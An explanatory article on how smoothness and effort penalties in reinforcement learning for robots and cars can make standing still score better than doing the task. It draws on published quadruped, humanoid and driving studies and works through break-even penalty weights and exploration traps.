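# How smoothness and effort limits in reinforcement learning can reward inactivity

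## What are smoothness and effort limits, and why are they used?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller to earn higher scores. Engineers who train robots this way rarely score only how well the robot does its task. They also deduct points for jerky commands and for effort, because otherwise the finished controller tends to make the robot shake, overheat its motors, and fail outside the simulator. These deductions are called smoothness limits and effort limits. They are common and usually work, but a robot that never moves satisfies almost all of them, and training sometimes produces a robot that stays still.

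### A robot learning to walk

Solo12 is a small open-source quadruped with twelve motorised joints. In *Controlling the Solo12 quadruped robot with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues trained it to walk at the speed a user commands. A hundred times a second, the robot's computer reads a *state*, which consists of the body's tilt and velocity, the joints' angles and speeds, some recent history, and the commanded speed. It uses the state to compute an *action*, which for Solo12 is twelve numbers, one for each joint. The rule that turns states into actions is called the *policy*, and here it is a neural network with three hidden layers.

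The twelve numbers are not torques. Each one shifts the target angle of a joint away from its place in a normal standing pose, and a simple feedback controller then pulls the joint towards the target, much as a damped spring would:

τ = Kₚ(q* − q) − K_d q̇

Here τ is the torque, q the joint's angle, q̇ its speed, q* the target angle, and the two K's are fixed gains. An output of all zeros therefore commands the standing pose rather than switching the motors off.

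After each action the simulator returns a *reward* r. The algorithm maximises the *return*, which adds up the rewards of a whole *episode*, meaning one run of practice (a hundred steps for Solo12, or fewer if the body touches the ground):

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the world. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. To find out what raises the return, the algorithm adds random noise to the actions and adjusts the network to favour the variations that did so. Aractingi and colleagues ran 300 simulated robots in parallel and collected about 300 million steps before running the policy on the real robot.

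### Why trained policies shake

If the reward measures only how well the robot matches its target speed, a policy that holds that speed with steady commands earns the same return as one that holds it with commands that flip back and forth at every step. The algorithm therefore doesn't favor the steady policy over the shaky one, but this doesn't yet explain why shaking is so common.

One cause is random exploration noise. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) point out in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* that this noise occasionally produces a fast, unnatural signal that happens to earn a high reward, and the network learns to reproduce it. Under the resulting policy, a slight change in the state causes a large change in the action. Sensor readings on a real robot change slightly all the time, so the robot visibly trembles.

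Agents can learn to oscillate even in problems without complicated physics. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a noiseless one-dimensional problem in which the agent observes its distance from a goal and the ideal action equals that distance. Their agents instead learned a policy close to an on-off switch and oscillated around the goal. The researchers suspect that agents learn this behavior early and that further training fails to correct it.

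A car's inertia hides the problem further by smoothing out rapid changes in its commands, so a steady command and a jittery one with the same average lead to nearly the same next state. *ZAPS-DA* (2026), a paper on vehicle control, argues that the learner's estimates of how good the two actions are will therefore be nearly equal. The argument concerns algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as soft actor-critic (SAC). It is less clear how widely the argument applies, since Mysore and colleagues found SAC to be one of the smoother algorithms in their tests.

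### What shaking and effort cost

*Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison. It tested seven smoothing methods against an untreated baseline on eight tasks, with nine training runs for each, and repeated three of the tasks on a real quadruped. When someone lifted the real robot or flipped it over, untreated policies tended to produce bursts of fast oscillation. For the handstand task, the researchers deployed the untreated policy only if its training had included randomised masses, friction and sensor noise, because they feared it would otherwise damage the robot. They cite actuator damage as the reason oscillation matters, though they did not measure wear. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) also lists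 shorter component life among the effects of oscillation.

Mysore and colleagues measured the current a quadrotor drone drew in flight. It averaged 22.87 amperes with an earlier neural controller, whose fast oscillations could overheat the motors, and 4.86 amperes with their smoothed controller. The smoothed controller also followed the pilot's commands less accurately, with a mean error of 9.28 degrees per second against 5.19, and was trained with a different reward, so smoothness may not account for the whole saving. Still, accurate flight doesn't require the extra current, since a conventional hand-tuned controller drew 8.07 amperes with an error of 5.01.

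Another reason is the move from simulation to hardware. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained policies in simulation to make a robot arm reach for targets, then ran them on the real arm without further training. The policies failed mainly through high-frequency oscillation. The arm's low-level controller was stable when it received smooth commands, and the shaking appeared only when the learned policy was issuing them. Slowing the policy from 100 decisions a second to 10 cut the share of runs that ended in jitter from 21.8% to 5.0%.

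Effort is a separate matter from smoothness, because a robot can move smoothly and still overheat. The heat in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the torque, and a legged robot carrying a load needs torque all the time. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Unitree A1 quadruped with a 3 kg load overheated in about five minutes under an ordinary policy, but walked for over thirteen minutes with a correction that took motor temperature into account. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree Go2 carrying 5 kg shut down from heat after 19 minutes, but walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, with a policy whose reward penalised predicted heating.

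### The measures

Write aₜ for the action at step t and δt for the time between steps. The common measures are these:

- *Action rate*, ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖², is the squared change in the action from one step to the next.
- The *second difference*, ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖², is the squared change in that change. A command that climbs at a constant rate costs nothing.
- *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, approximately ‖(accelerationₜ − accelerationₜ₋₁)/δt‖.
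- *Torque* usually enters as a sum of squares over the joints, Στ².
- *Mechanical power* is torque times joint speed, Σ|τq̇|. The absolute value keeps a braking joint from earning credit.

Action rate and second difference describe commands, while jerk describes movement, and how they relate depends on what the commands control. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) explains this for robot arms. If the policy commands positions, rapid fluctuations in its output add directly to the position error, and the controller's gain multiplies them into jumps in torque. If the policy commands velocities, the fluctuations largely average out when the velocities are integrated into positions.

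Mysore and colleagues also introduced a smoothness measure for a whole recorded signal, which Christmann and colleagues adopted. It splits the actions into frequencies and computes Sm = (2/(n·fₛ)) Σ Mᵢfᵢ, where Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies and fₛ is the sampling rate. Large, high-frequency components raise the score, so a lower score means smoother actions.

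### How the terms add up: the Solo12 reward

The task reward for Solo12 is 6.0 × exp(−‖V* − V‖²), where V* is the commanded velocity (forward, sideways and turning) and V the actual one. Perfect tracking earns 6 per step. From this Aractingi and colleagues subtract eight terms:

| What the term penalises | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Low swinging feet | Σ over feet of (height − 6 cm)² × √(horizontal speed) | 20.0 |
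| Slipping feet | Σ over feet on the ground of (horizontal speed)² | 0.07 |
| Tilt | roll² + pitch² | 3.0 |
| Bouncing | (vertical body speed)² | 1.2 |
| Distance from the standing pose | ‖q − q of standing pose‖² | 0.5 |
| Power loss | Σ over joints of friction loss + heat in the windings | 2.0 |
| Action rate | ‖q*ₜ − q*ₜ₋₁‖² | 2.5 |
| Second difference | ‖q*ₜ − 2q*ₜ₋₁ + q*ₜ₋₂‖² | 1.5 |

The power term counts only losses, not useful mechanical work. The friction loss is τ_f·q̇ and the heat loss is (τ + τ_f)²/4.81, both in watts, where τ_f is the torque that overcomes friction in the joint.

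The *penalty weights* in the last column are hard to interpret without the units of the quantities they multiply. The largest, 20.0, multiplies squared metres, so a foot that skims the ground at 1 m/s is penalised only 20 × 0.06² = 0.07 per step. The published power weight, which multiplies watts, is puzzling. A policy trained with it drew 12 W in a test at top speed, which would make the power term 24 per step, while the task reward is at most 6. Presumably the code rescales the term and the article doesn't mention it. Similar problems are likely when weights are copied from one robot to another.

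Only some of the eight terms are smoothness or effort limits. In *Athena-WBC*, a study of humanoid motion, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish penalties that keep the robot within what is physically feasible (limits on joint angle, joint speed and torque, and foot slip) from penalties that favor caution. The second kind penalizes either effort, such as torque magnitude, or change over time, such as action rate.

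### Penalties, caps and screening

In the Solo12 reward, each limit is a *weighted penalty*, which means the designer multiplies a measure by a weight and subtracts the result from the task reward. The weight sets how much extra task reward is needed to offset each unit increase in the measure. When Aractingi and colleagues raised the power weight from 0 to 4, average power fell from 17.7 to 10.2 W, and the error in speed rose from 0.079 to 0.145 m/s. Xie and colleagues call the action-rate penalty the prevailing approach for walking robots, but complain about the manual tuning it takes. Christmann and colleagues note that the policy may go on oscillating if the weight is too small and "might prefer to not do much at all" if it is too large.

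With a *cap*, the designer asks for the highest task return among policies that keep a measure such as average action rate below a number d. A policy gains nothing from being smoother than the cap requires, and one that exceeds the cap is ruled out no matter how much task reward it gets.

*Screening* comes after training, when an engineer measures finished policies and keeps or rejects them by their scores. Jiang and colleagues removed the effort and change-over-time penalties from a humanoid's training and found that the new policy tracked more motions successfully on their harder test set, 95.33% against 91.81%. However, its average action rate rose from 0.54 to 1.46, so they judged it unfit for deployment. A smoothness score used alone can pass a robot that doesn't attempt its task. Bronars and colleagues flagged a run as jittery if the joint speeds in its last two seconds varied by more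 than 0.04 rad/s. This threshold separated shaking arms from settled ones very cleanly, but it would also have passed an arm that had never started moving towards its target. They used it only to count jitter, and measured tracking error separately.

A designer can also build smoothness into the network or its training loss without changing the reward, as most of the methods in the 2024 benchmark do.

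### What counts as doing nothing

Stillness by itself is not a fault. A quadruped with a commanded speed of zero ought to stand still, and an arm that has reached its target ought to settle. An *inactive policy*, in the sense used from here on, is one that avoids a penalty by barely moving or acting *and so fails the task*. Which behaviour that turns out to be depends on the measure, because the measures reach zero in different places:

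| Measure | Zero for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate, Sm | Any constant output | Robot frozen in one pose; a wheel under a constant speed command also qualifies |
| Second difference | Constant or steadily climbing output | As above, or a joint target that moves at an even pace |
| Jerk | Constant acceleration | Body at rest, or in steady motion |
| Torque | Limp joints | Robot collapsed on the floor |
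| Mechanical power | Rigid stance, or limp joints | Robot locked upright, however hard its motors strain |
| Solo12 power loss | Joints both limp and still | Robot lying down |

Several of these terms can be zero during motion, as when a car cruises in a straight line. But walking requires legs to swing, stop and swing back, so a robot like Solo12 must keep changing its joint targets, and its joints must keep doing work.

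When a Solo12 holds its standing pose on flat ground, its feet neither swing nor slip, its body is level, and its joint targets do not change, so six of the eight penalties are exactly zero. The joints sag slightly under the robot's weight, which adds a small pose penalty. The remaining penalty comes from the heat produced by holding the body up, about 0.2 W for a joint that exerts 1 N·m, and less if the legs are straighter. Aractingi and colleagues observed that the agent may learn to stand still because this satisfies several penalties at once, and they phased the penalties in gradually to prevent it.

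The basic reinforcement learning scheme gives an agent no inherent tendency towards rest. Movement uses an animal's energy and risks injury, but a simulated agent is penalised for moving only if its reward function includes such a penalty. In a video game with fifteen possible actions, "do nothing" is just one of them, and the network performs the same computation whichever it picks. For Solo12, an output of zeros is one point among all the joint targets the policy could send. Under the speed reward alone, that output is rewarded only for the speed it produces. An action-rate penalty changes this by penalising varying outputs more than constant ones, and a torque penalty similarly favours limp joints.

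## When does doing nothing score better than doing the task?

A robot that stands still loses task reward but avoids the smoothness penalty. If the penalty it avoids is larger than the reward it loses, standing still scores higher than walking, and an algorithm that maximises the return will favour it. An engineer can calculate the penalty weight at which this happens in advance.

### The break-even weight

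Let R be a policy's average task reward per step, C its average action rate and w the penalty weight, so that the policy scores R − wC per step. A robot that holds one pose has an action rate of zero and scores R₀ whatever the weight. A walking robot scores R₁ − wC₁. The two scores are equal at

w* = (R₁ − R₀) / C₁

This is the *break-even weight*. Above it, standing still scores higher.

The fraction's numerator is the task reward gained by acting, so it depends on how much a motionless robot earns. Terms that both policies collect in full, such as a bonus for an upright body, cancel out. For measures that are not zero at rest, such as the torque that holds a robot up, the denominator becomes C₁ − C₀. Discounting doesn't affect the comparison as long as both policies earn steadily and last the whole episode, because it scales both scores by the same factor.

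### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers. A robot receives a command to walk at 0.5 m/s, and its task reward per step is

exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25)

The formula itself is common. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a study of quadrupeds walking on a bridge that moves up and down, uses it with the same 0.25 and a task weight of 2.0. In the example the task weight is 1, and the robot has three policies to choose from:

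| Policy | Speed | Task reward | Action rate | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 m/s | 0.37 | 0 | – |
| Clumsy early gait | 0.2 m/s | 0.70 | 6 | 0.33 / 6 ≈ 0.055 |
| Skilled gait | 0.5 m/s | 1.00 | 2 | 0.63 / 2 ≈ 0.32 |

Standing still earns more than a third of the maximum because the exponential falls off gradually. The speed error is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and exp(−1) is 0.37. The scores after the penalty depend on the weight:

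| Penalty weight | Standing still | Clumsy gait | Skilled gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | −2.30 | 0.00 |

Below a weight of 0.055, a robot that stumbles forwards scores better than one that stands still, and its score rises as its gait improves.

Between 0.055 and 0.32, standing still scores better than the clumsy gait but worse than the skilled one. A robot that has not yet learned to walk well therefore scores higher by standing still, and this can stop training early. The penalty also doesn't show the robot how to walk smoothly. As Xie and colleagues note, it relies on random exploration to discover smooth behaviour.

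Above 0.32, standing still is the true optimum. A longer training run or a better algorithm would only find it more reliably.

A robot may stand still at a penalty weight of 0.1 and at 0.5, either because standing still scores better than walking or because training failed to find a gait that scores higher. If an earlier run produced a working gait, an engineer can distinguish these problems by comparing the current weight with that gait's break-even weight, above which standing still scores better than the gait.

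A real robot has many more than three policies. Standing still is optimal only if the weight exceeds the break-even weight of every other policy. Suppose the robot could also shuffle at 0.1 m/s with an action rate of 0.3. The shuffle would earn a task reward of 0.53, and it would outscore the skilled gait at weights above about 0.28 and standing still at weights below about 0.53. It also counts as an inactive policy, since it reaches only a fifth of the commanded speed. The rest of the example assumes that no such gait exists.

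Performance can also suffer long before a robot stops moving. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) varied the weight of a penalty on incoherent actions while a simulated robot arm assembled furniture. As the weight rose, the arm's average speed and acceleration fell. The success rate rose at first and then declined, which the paper attributes to the arm losing its ability to correct its movements. The paper measured smoothness by average speed and acceleration, so a motionless arm would get a perfect score on both.

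### Slow and fast commands

One policy usually has to handle a range of commanded speeds, and the break-even weight varies with the speed. If the command in the example drops to 0.25 m/s, a motionless robot earns exp(−0.25) = 0.78. Walking adds only 0.22, so if the skilled gait still has an action rate of 2, its break-even weight falls to about 0.11. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the best policy walks when the command is 0.5 m/s but stands still when it is 0.25 m/s.

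| Commanded speed | Task reward for standing still | Break-even weight of a perfect gait with action rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.02 | 0.49 |

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the action rate stays at 2. A robot could instead walk slowly by keeping its rhythm and shortening its steps. Halving every joint movement would cut the action rate to a quarter, because the measure is a square, and the break-even weight would not fall. But a leg has to lift its foot clear of the ground however short the step is, so part of the action rate remains. To keep the break-even weight at 0.32 or above, the gait at 0.25 m/s would need an action rate of 0.7 or less.

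Effort penalties can produce the opposite pattern. A robot generally needs more power to move faster, but the task reward it gains by moving is capped, so the ratio of reward gained to power used falls at high speeds. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, report that a fixed weight on motor power usually works only in a narrow range of speeds.

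Their own reward divides power by speed. It adds a bonus α·E to the tracking reward, where

E = exp(−power / (1000·|forward speed| + 500·|turning speed|))

With α = 1, a simulated Unitree Go1 quadruped walked, trotted and ran at commanded speeds up to 2.5 m/s. With α = 1.5, its speed dropped to zero for every command above 1.9 m/s.

At these speeds, α = 1 is safe because standing still can't score better than tracking the command perfectly. A robot that stands still at a command of 1.9 m/s earns practically no speed reward. If it collects the whole energy bonus, its reward is about α. (The formula gives 0/0 at perfect rest, so whether it collects the bonus depends on the code.) A robot that tracks the command perfectly earns 1 + αE, which is higher whenever 1 is greater than α(1 − E). This is always true for α = 1, because E is greater than zero. For α = 1.5, standing still scores higher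 if E is below a third, but the moving robot would have to use more than about 1,100 joules per metre, which would be very high for such a small robot. The Go1 may therefore have stopped because training never found a good fast gait, although Liang and colleagues also multiply the whole reward by a factor that shrinks with jerky actions and collisions, which gives standing still another advantage.

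### Smoothness as a bonus

Some designers give a bonus for smoothness. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) does this for a robot with legs and an arm. For each joint, it computes exp(−|aₜ − aₜ₋₁|/σ), where aₜ is the joint's command at step t and σ sets the sensitivity. It then averages over the joints of the legs or arm and multiplies by a weight ω. A joint whose command never changes scores 1, so a motionless robot gets the full bonus.

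The bonus creates the same incentive as a penalty, but with a limit on its size. A moving robot can lose at most ω, however jerky it is, so acting scores higher whenever it gains more than ω in task reward. In the invented example, the clumsy gait gains 0.33 over standing still, so with ω below 0.33 it would score higher whatever its action rate. The drawback of this limit is that once a robot is very jerky, further jerkiness barely lowers its reward.

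### How much a motionless robot earns under published rewards

The number that divides the squared speed error, 0.25 in the example, determines how much reward a motionless robot earns. For Solo12 the number is 1, so a robot that stands still when commanded to move at 0.5 m/s earns 4.67 of the possible 6 for its speed. *Around the World* (2026), which describes a 270-gram quadruped, uses 0.005, and a motionless robot earns practically nothing at the same command. The command would have to be as low as 0.07 m/s for it to earn 37% of the maximum.

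A narrow formula like this removes most of the reward for standing still, but also the reward for a first attempt. With 0.005 in the invented example, the break-even weight of the skilled gait rises from 0.32 to 0.5. The clumsy gait, which misses the command by 0.3 m/s, now earns almost nothing, so its break-even weight drops to practically zero. The range of weights in which standing still beats the clumsy gait but not the skilled one therefore widens at both ends.

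The table below applies the break-even formula to three published rewards at a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s. It counts only the speed reward and the action-rate penalty.

| Reward | Maximum speed reward | Speed reward for standing still | Action-rate weight | Action rate above which standing still beats perfect tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridge the Gap* | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 126 |
| *Around the World* | 3.0 | about 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
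| Solo12 | 6.0 | 4.67 | 2.5 | 0.53 |

The values in the last column are useful only when compared with the action rate of a working gait on the same robot, because the units differ between robots. Solo12's action rate is in squared radians of joint angle. If another robot's software multiplies the network's output by a quarter before sending it to the joints, the same movement has sixteen times the action rate when measured at the network's output. This may explain part of the wide spread in published weights. *MPC-Injection* (2026), also on quadrupeds, uses a weight of 0.045, which lies between the values in the table, but the weight alone isn't enough to tell whether standing still would score better than walking.

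### Caps

A motionless robot satisfies every cap on action rate. The same is true of effort caps, although the robot may have to lie down.

However, a policy earns nothing for being smoother than the cap requires, so satisfying the cap does not by itself give it the highest score. In the invented example, a cap of 3 rules out the clumsy gait and permits the skilled one. No penalty is subtracted, so the skilled gait scores 1.00 and standing still scores 0.37. A cap of 1 rules out both gaits, which makes standing still the best permitted policy. No algorithm can then find a permitted policy that succeeds at the task, because none exists.

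A designer who uses a cap therefore needs to know the lowest action rate at which the robot can do its task. The action rate of a working policy is only an upper bound on that minimum. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their humanoid's smoothness penalties with the smoothing loss of Mysore and colleagues, its action rate rose from 0.54 to 0.85. A cap of 0.6 would have allowed only the policy trained with the penalties. With a cap of 0.3, the designer would have no evidence that any policy could stay under the cap and still do the task.

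The effect of a cap also depends on what it averages over. Suppose the robot in the example receives commands of 0.5 and 0.25 m/s equally often, needs an action rate of 2 to follow either, and has to keep its average action rate over all commands at or below 1. It can then walk at most half the time. It earns 0.89 on average if it walks only at the faster command and 0.68 if it walks only at the slower one. The best permitted policy therefore stands still at the slow command, as it did under a weighted penalty. Many algorithms enforce a cap by adjusting a penalty weight during training, so break-even weights matter for them too.

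### A quadruped that could stay in place

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (Coholich, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) describes an inactive policy and a reward term added to prevent it. In the paper's controller for a simulated quadruped, a high-level policy chooses where the feet should land and a low-level policy moves the legs. The low-level policy adjusts a built-in generator that cycles the feet through a trot. It can change the generator's frequency, the step length, the standing height and the position of each foot.

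The low-level policy earns most of its reward for hitting footstep targets. Three further terms favour a robot that has stopped moving:

- *Foot stay* pays for keeping a foot on its previous target. The researchers added it because the robot might otherwise move its feet off the targets as soon as it had hit them.
- *Foot slip* deducts a penalty for each foot on the ground that slides more than 2 cm in one step.
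- *Smoothness* penalises the size of the second difference of the actions.

A robot that stands on its old targets with a constant output receives the full foot-stay reward and incurs neither penalty. A trotting robot also receives foot-stay reward for the feet on the ground, but it risks slipping and has to vary its output.

To discourage this policy, the researchers added a *swing-phase reward*. The robot receives a reward equal to the generator's frequency whenever the generator is in the part of its cycle when feet should be in the air. That part is half the cycle, so the robot receives f/2 per step on average at a steady frequency f, and nothing when the generator is stopped. The term therefore raises R₁ in the break-even formula without changing R₀. But it rewards cycling the legs, which a robot can do by trotting on the spot, so the incentive to travel still has to come from the reward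 for hitting new targets. Coholich and colleagues report no training run without the swing-phase reward, so their paper doesn't establish how often the inactive policy would have appeared or how much the term contributed.

The high-level policy had a similar problem. It chooses footstep targets using the low-level policy's *value function*, a network that predicts future reward. Choosing the targets with the highest predicted reward makes the robot step in place, so the researchers added a term for progress in a chosen direction. The robot then travelled, but on ten of twelve test terrains it covered less distance than a policy trained without the two levels. The researchers suspect their method favours safe footsteps.

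### When acting can end in a fall or a crash

The break-even formula assumes that the moving robot lasts as long as the motionless one, but a fall can end the episode and forfeit all later reward. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a humanoid trained from scratch tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams. It never learned to cross them with an exponential speed reward alone.

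Chen and colleagues' reward weights give a rough idea of how likely success must be for crossing to score better than standing still. A humanoid that stands upright under a command to walk straight ahead earns 2.0 per step for its turning rate, which is correctly zero, and 1.1 for its posture, or 3.1 in total. One that crosses successfully earns up to 2.0 more for its speed, bringing the total to 5.1. If standing still earned no speed reward and a failed attempt ended the episode at once, crossing would be worthwhile only with a chance of success above 3.1/5.1, or 61%. They added a bonus of 1.5 for moving at roughly the commanded speed, which lowers the threshold to 47%. This calculation leaves out their penalties, including an action-rate penalty with a weight of 0.1.

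Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used the same kind of comparison to check published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and selected ten for close study, asking the papers' authors for missing details. For each reward function, they estimated the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a car that reaches its destination. They added up the rewards without discounting and assumed that the successful car incurred no avoidable penalties. They could do this for nine of the ten reward functions, but not for the tenth, because cars could not crash in that task.

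Most people would rank success first, staying parked second and crashing last. Only two of the nine reward functions produced this order, and the other seven scored crashing above staying parked. All nine scored success above staying parked, so none made inactivity the best policy. The common fault was that the penalty for crashing was too small relative to the reward for progress. In the reward for the CARLA driving simulator, for example, a car gets 1 point per metre and loses at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashes after 500 metres scores 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

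The reward for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, subtracts 0.1 points per time step and a smoothness penalty of 0.1 points per acceleration. A car that stays parked until the two-minute limit loses 120 points. A successful drive takes 29.6 seconds, so it loses 29.6 points for time, and it includes about 18.2 accelerations. Driving therefore scores 90.4 points higher before the smoothness penalty, and staying parked would win only if the penalty per acceleration were more than 90.4/18.2, or about 5 points, which is 50 times the published value. This margin comes entirely from the time penalty, which keeps accumulating while the car is parked.

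Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car would have to arrive safely for driving and staying parked to score the same. If p is the probability of success, they solve

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the return of each drive. For LeTS-Drive p is 0.96, equivalent to one collision per 1.02 km. (The paper's printed return for the crash, −515.71, leaves out a term for the car's speed. The value of p matches the correct figure, about −2,342.) LeTS-Drive was the most cautious of the nine, yet its reward would favour driving over staying parked even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

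These counts cover papers from 2017 to 2020 and probably understate how often a first draft of a reward function favours inactivity. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A team would have noticed a car that never moved and changed the weights before publication. Some designs also ended the episode when the car stopped without good reason, so it could not collect reward while parked.

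Knox and colleagues discuss a possible defence of the low collision penalties. With a large penalty, a car that still drives badly would correctly learn that it is safer not to drive, and might then never gain the experience it needs to improve. They suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

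## Why does training stop at inactivity when a better policy exists?

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the robot in the invented example scores 0.80 per step for its skilled gait but only 0.37 for standing still. Training can nevertheless end with the robot standing still because the algorithm compares the current policy only with slight variations of it. If the current policy is standing still, those variations score lower. Standing still is then a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it even though a better policy exists.

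### How the trap closes

Most of the algorithms that train walking robots add their exploration noise directly to the network's output:

a = μ(s) + σε

Here μ(s) is the network's output in state s, ε is random noise drawn anew for each joint at each step, and σ is the size of the noise, which the algorithm usually adjusts along with the network. After a batch of practice, the algorithm shifts μ towards actions that led to more return than usual from that state, and away from those that led to less.

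Suppose the robot is standing and the noise moves its joints slightly. The body rocks but the feet stay where they are, so the robot gains no speed and incurs a penalty for changing its commands. A larger disturbance makes it stumble forwards. The stumble earns some task reward, but at a weight of 0.1 the penalty exceeds that reward. Both small and large movements score below standing still, so the update reduces movement. A skilled gait would score higher, but it requires the legs to alternate in coordination for many steps, which independent noise almost never produces.

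The penalty also applies to the noise itself. If a robot has n joints and its average output never changes, its action rate is still

E‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² = 2nσ²

With twelve joints and σ = 0.3, the noise contributes 2.16 to the action rate, slightly more than the action rate of the skilled gait. At a weight of 0.1, this adds a penalty of 0.22 per step. Reducing σ to 0.1 cuts the penalty to 0.02, and the algorithm can make this improvement immediately, without learning anything about walking.

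Less noise makes a gait much harder to find. If a useful leg movement needs a joint's command to deviate from the standing pose by at least 0.6, the noise achieves this on 4.6% of steps when σ is 0.3, and on about two steps in a billion when σ is 0.1. Many implementations add an *entropy bonus*, which favours larger noise, but it must outweigh the penalty to keep the noise from shrinking. Once the noise is small, the robot stops generating the experience it needs to learn that walking is better, and more training of the same kind is unlikely to help.

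### Training often starts at standing still

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) described this problem in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, after training a four-legged robot called ANYmal. Low penalties on joint torque and speed led to unnatural motion, and high penalties led the robot to stand still. Their explanation is that standing is "already a good local minimum" when motion carries a high penalty. (They minimise a cost, so their minimum corresponds to an optimum here.) They present this as practical experience from training.

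Hwangbo and colleagues' policy outputs target joint positions, and they note that such a policy "starts as a standing controller". A new network's outputs are typically close to zero, which on a robot like Solo12 commands the standing pose. A policy that outputs torques has no such default, and they report that it initially makes the robot fall in many of its attempts.

Starting from a standing position has the advantage that the robot doesn't spend its early training on the floor. But it also means that training begins at the inactive policy, so the robot will still be standing there at the end if the algorithm never moves away from that policy.

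The tendency to stand still shows early in training, so Hwangbo and colleagues watched for it in the first hundred iterations when setting their initial penalties, which they strengthened later. They also ended a training session when average performance had not improved by a set amount within 300 iterations. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but a robot that has settled into standing still would also trigger it, so convergence is weak evidence that a run has found a good policy.

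### Action costs and delayed rewards

In the invented example, the agent gets a small speed reward even for a clumsy attempt. Some tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds, and in those tasks even a small effort penalty can stop it from ever succeeding.

Continuous mountain car is a standard small test problem of this kind. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal on the hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The action is a force between −1 and 1. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) describes the reward as 100 points for reaching the goal, plus a term that depends on the action. The aim is to reach the goal with as little energy as possible.

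Suppose the deduction is 0.1a² per step. A car that applies full force for 200 steps scores 80 if it reaches the goal and −20 if it doesn't. A car that never moves scores 0. Until the car first reaches the goal, all its experience indicates that applying less force is better. *GEP-PG* (2018) calls this reward "deceptive" for that reason. According to the paper, gradient-based learning succeeds only if the car reaches the goal soon enough for the goal reward to overcome the tendency to stop accelerating. The paper's method first uses a separate search to collect a wide variety of drives, then gives them to the learning algorithm as stored experience.

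The paper also points out that the best policy is close to failure. It uses the smallest forces that still get the car up the hill, so with slightly less force the car misses the goal and the 100 points. An effort penalty therefore pushes a policy that already succeeds closer to failure.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, ran experiments that isolate the effect of an action cost. They compared three kinds of policy:

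- A *Gaussian* policy can choose any action between −1 and 1.
- A *bang-bang* policy can choose only −1 or 1 for each joint.
- A *bang-off-bang* policy can choose −1, 0 or 1.

They trained all three with the same algorithm on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs, and running on four. Each task came in three versions. The dense version gives partial credit for partial success. The sparse version gives much less. For example, the walker earns nothing on any step where its original reward is below half the maximum. The third version is also sparse, and it subtracts half of the mean squared action from the reward at every step.

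| Version | Gaussian | Bang-off-bang | Bang-bang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |
| Sparse reward (cart and walker) | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task faster |
| Sparse reward with action cost | Return falls to 0 | Return falls to 0 | Learns the task but keeps paying the cost |

All three policies reached similar scores on the cart and walker tasks without the action penalty, so the penalty accounts for the failures there.

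The bang-bang policy avoided this failure because the cost could not influence it. Its actions are always −1 or 1, so their square is always 1 and the deduction is 0.5 per step whatever the policy does. Subtracting the same amount from every policy doesn't change which one is best. The bang-off-bang policy differs only in that it can also output zero, which was enough to make training fail.

Under this reward, acting could earn more than the zero return from inactivity. The task reward can reach 1 per step, so a policy that earned all of it with extreme actions throughout would still net 0.5 per step, or 500 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The Gaussian policy can produce those extreme actions, so its inactivity came from a failure to explore.

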